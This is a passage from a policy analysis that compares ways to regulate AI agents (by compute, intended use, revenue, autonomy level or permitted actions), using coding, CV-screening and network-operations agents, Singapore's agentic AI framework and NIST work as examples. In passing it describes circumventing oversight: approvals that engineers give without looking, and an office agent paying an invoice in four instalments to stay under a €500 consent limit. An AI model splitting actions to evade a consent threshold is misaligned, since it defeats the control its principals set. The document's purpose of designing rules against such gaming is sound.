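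David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The charge is that an established company wants rules that keep its competitors out. The charge is weak against duties that apply only to the largest developers, since these would bind Anthropic but not a newcomer. It is stronger against the power to block training. A refusal would do more harm to a challenger that needs one very large run to catch up than to a company that already sells a leading model, so the effect on competition depends heavily on who decides and on what evidence.

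None of Amodei's measures would specify what the furniture chain's network agent may change. A law would have to regulate the agent itself to do that.

### Certificates for autonomy

Feng and colleagues propose a scale of autonomy from level 1 (the user operates the agent) to level 5 (the user only observes), along with autonomy certificates. An independent body would examine an agent's model, tools and instructions, test its behavior, and certify the highest level at which it may operate in a given environment. If the agent or its environment changed significantly, the developer would need a new certificate. Other companies could ask to see the certificate before letting the agent into their systems.

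This trigger would cover an increase in autonomy that the EU's categories miss. When the furniture chain's manager lets the network agent make changes itself instead of suggesting them to an engineer, the agent goes from a low level to level 4 or 5. If the agent were certified for level 2, the manager would have to have it reassessed before allowing this.

The difficulty is that the manager can make this change with one setting. Anthropic's study of Claude Code showed that users do change such settings. A one-sentence instruction can have the same effect, since an agent that has to follow a written procedure becomes more autonomous when someone tells it to use its own judgement. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), treats an agent's instructions as one of the two main influences on its autonomy, along with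 human involvement.

A certificate could instead apply to the highest level the product allows. The provider would then have to build in a limit that customers cannot remove, or obtain a certificate for level 5. This would prevent the simplest form of gaming, but it would treat cautious and reckless customers' agents alike if they were the same product.

Autonomy levels work better inside one organisation, because it controls the settings. MSD, a pharmaceutical company with 75,000 employees and a case study in the Singapore framework, sorts agents into five levels of agency. The lowest levels get a quick review, the middle ones an impact assessment, and the highest ones a review by the company's technical architects. MSD is also building software to enforce its policies while agents run, and will not enable the higher levels of autonomy until that software is in place. However, MSD's levels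 also depend on permissions and data, so they measure more than autonomy in Feng's sense.

A provider could also satisfy the test with approvals that mean little. Suppose the network agent proposes 400 changes a day and an engineer must accept each one. This takes 3 hours and 20 minutes at 30 seconds per change, but only 20 minutes at 3 seconds per change, when the engineer is probably accepting them without checking. The agent is at level 4 in both cases. The IMDA suggests monitoring how often people override an agent and how quickly they respond, which would help distinguish the two cases. But a low override rate can also mean that the agent is usually right, so an inspector would have to add some deliberately bad proposals and see whether the engineer rejects them.

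California law already includes a limited autonomy test. One part of its definition of catastrophic risk covers cyberattacks and crimes that a model commits with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". That part would not apply if a person really approved each step of an attack. Because the oversight must be "meaningful", a developer should not be able to rely on approvals that somebody gave without looking, although courts will have to decide how much attention is enough.

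A certificate could distinguish a version of the coding agent that proposes changes from one that deploys them unattended. It would be of little use for the CV-screening agent, which has low autonomy if it only ranks applicants and a manager sends the invitations, even though its ranking can decide who gets an interview.

### What an agent can change, and for whom

The Singapore framework separates autonomy from "action-space", the range of actions that an agent's tools and permissions allow, and divides risk factors the same way. Action-space mainly affects how bad a mistake would be, which depends on whether the agent can reach sensitive data or outside systems, whether it can write as well as read, and whether someone can undo its actions. Autonomy, task complexity and exposure to untrusted content affect how likely a mistake is.

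Nannini and colleagues reach a similar position from EU law. They argue that an agent's legal profile depends on its domain, the kind of external actions it performs and whose rights those actions affect. A provider's basic task is therefore to list every external action, data flow, connected system and affected group of people. Their purpose is to find out which existing laws apply, but a legislature could use the same inventory to define a new class. For the three agents it might begin like this:

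| Agent | What it can change | Whether someone can undo it | Who is affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Source code, and live systems if it can deploy | Code usually, deleted live data perhaps not | Everyone who uses the software |
| CV-screening | The order of a list | The list easily, a missed interview hardly ever | Every applicant |
| Network-operations | Servers, firewall rules and staff accounts in all shops | Most settings, but not a lost day's sales | Staff, customers and the chain itself |

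The network agent finally stands out because it can change many shops at once. A version that only reads logs would have an almost empty second column, so the test separates two products that a list of uses would group together as "network operations". The coding agent's class would depend on whether it can deploy to live systems. The CV-screening agent changes almost nothing, so a test based on access and reversibility alone would miss it. It is covered only by the last column, on whose interests an action affects, and answering that question soon requires considering the agent's intended use.

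At Bank of Singapore, an OCBC subsidiary, agents read clients' tax and company documents and draft a memo on the source of their wealth. The agents start only when a predefined workflow triggers them, and people approve the memo. Their permissions are narrow, but a bad draft could still influence how the bank treats a client.

Nannini and colleagues would also use the inventory while an agent is running. They arrange it in four levels, which for the network agent might be a domain (IT operations), a process (network maintenance), a type of decision (changing a firewall rule) and a single action (closing one port in all shops on a Saturday morning). Each action inherits the risk rating of the levels above it, and live information can raise that rating. The same firewall change could then go through automatically in a test shop at night but need an engineer's approval when the shops are full.

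### Sorting actions in practice

Dayos, an automation company in Singapore, used such factors to sort its internal IT support requests into three tiers before handing the work to an agent. It scored each type of request on how bad an error would be, whether someone could undo the action, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Tier | Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
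|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act without an engineer, with an audit of a sample every two weeks |
| 2 | 30% | Changes to accounts, failed connections | Diagnose and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 3 | 10% | Live software releases, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing |

The figures also give an idea of how much autonomy one company grants agents, which handle three fifths of its requests without an engineer. Dayos counts a password reset as fully reversible, but that is true only of the password itself. If the agent resets it for an impostor, nobody can undo what the impostor has read in the meantime. The tiers also overlap, since granting an access request (tier 1) often changes someone's permissions (tier 3). The class can therefore depend on what the person filling in the form calls the action.

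A legal version would attract more deliberate gaming. The office agent needs consent for any payment above €500, but it could pay the €1,840 invoice in four instalments of €460. A rule about single actions would therefore need a cumulative limit, such as a weekly maximum per supplier. A company could also split permissions among several agents, so that one reads confidential files and another sends mail. Regulators would have to assess the agents together, as the European Commission proposes for agents that jointly rank applicants.

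Agents that operate a computer through its screen and keyboard are harder to classify. As the IMDA notes, such an agent can take any action that a person can take with a computer and browser, without a specific tool for each. Its inventory would list only "computer", so the person classifying it would have to look at the accounts it can log in to. If the office agent's bank login let it view payments but not make them, its access to the screen would matter much less.

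Permissions are easy to inspect when the limits are set in access controls and not just in the agent's instructions. The Singapore framework recommends giving each agent its own verifiable identity, linking it to a responsible person or department, and recording all agents and their permissions in a central system. It also notes that current identity systems work poorly for agents that serve several people or create other agents.

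An inspector could use such a register to see what the network agent was able to do on any given day. The provider cannot supply this information before the sale, because the customer sets the permissions. A law would therefore need to classify the product by the widest permissions it supports, or place the duty on the customer that grants them. MSD combines limits of both kinds. By default, it confines agents built into other companies' software to that software, whatever the vendor allows.

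### Voluntary frameworks and binding rules

Singapore launched its framework for agentic AI in January 2026. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as the first comprehensive guide of its kind for companies. A revised version followed in May, with comments from more than 60 companies. The framework is voluntary, although organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. It sets no weights or cut-offs for its risk factors, so two companies could rate the same agent differently, which is acceptable in guidance but would not be in a statute with fines.

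The United States has taken a similar route through its standards institute, NIST. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), which began in February, supports industry-led standards, develops open protocols that agents use to communicate, and researches security and identity. Its early output was mostly consultations. One was about agent security, and another was about a concept paper on how organisations can identify agents and authorise their actions. The paper was open for comment until 2 April, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Releases Concept Paper on AI Agent Identity, Authorization Controls*.

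In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued a NIST series on agents' identity and authorisation. The same month, NIST, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency listed ten practices for incidents with rogue agents, from preparation to reporting, according to *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026). These are also voluntary. The work on identity could still matter for regulation, because a rule based on permissions is hard to enforce unless investigators can tell which agent acted and who authorised it.

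Binding laws elsewhere mostly use familiar categories. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, sets duties for high-impact uses and for models above a compute threshold. China's 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services that produce text, images and other content for the public. Both can cover agents, but neither, as originally adopted, made agents a separate category.

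### Cost, timing and resistance to gaming

The five triggers differ most in when somebody can apply them and in who has to do the work.

| Trigger | Cost of classifying | When the answer is known | Easiest way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Low, a calculation by the developer | Before training | Distil a larger model, or use more compute at run time |
| Intended use | Low for specialised products, higher for general ones | Before sale | Exclude high-risk uses in writing |
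| Developer's revenue | Very low | At the start of each year | Let a small company build the agent |
| Autonomy | High if an outside body tests each agent | Before use, until someone changes a setting | Add approvals that nobody reads |
| Permitted actions | Moderate, an inventory for each installation | When the customer sets permissions, and after each change | Split actions, or grant one very broad tool |

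The triggers that are easy to apply rely on facts that exist before anyone uses the agent, so they can classify it early but can't reflect permissions a manager grants later. Classifying by autonomy or permitted actions can reflect those changes, but someone has to keep the classification up to date, which would be a waste of effort for most agents.

Permitted actions make a better legal trigger than autonomy. An inspector can check in a few minutes whether the network agent has write access to the firewalls, and a false answer is easy to prove. Finding out whether an engineer really reviews 400 proposals a day takes much longer. Autonomy is still useful as a second condition, because broad permissions are less dangerous when a person must approve each use.

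A law could limit the burden by covering only agents that can make irreversible changes, or changes across many systems, without a person's consent. It would cover the network agent once the manager let it act alone in all the shops, and the coding agent once it gained the power to delete live systems. It would not cover the CV-screening agent, which is acceptable where another law already covers recruitment, as the AI Act will from December 2027.

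The duties could also be as modest as naming a person in charge, keeping a log, testing a way to restore the old settings, and trying a change in one shop before making it in the rest. A company that runs its network competently already does most of this. It would be harder to make sure a furniture chain knows that changing a permission has given it legal duties. The agent's provider could solve much of this problem by showing a warning when the manager changes the setting, and the law could require that warning.
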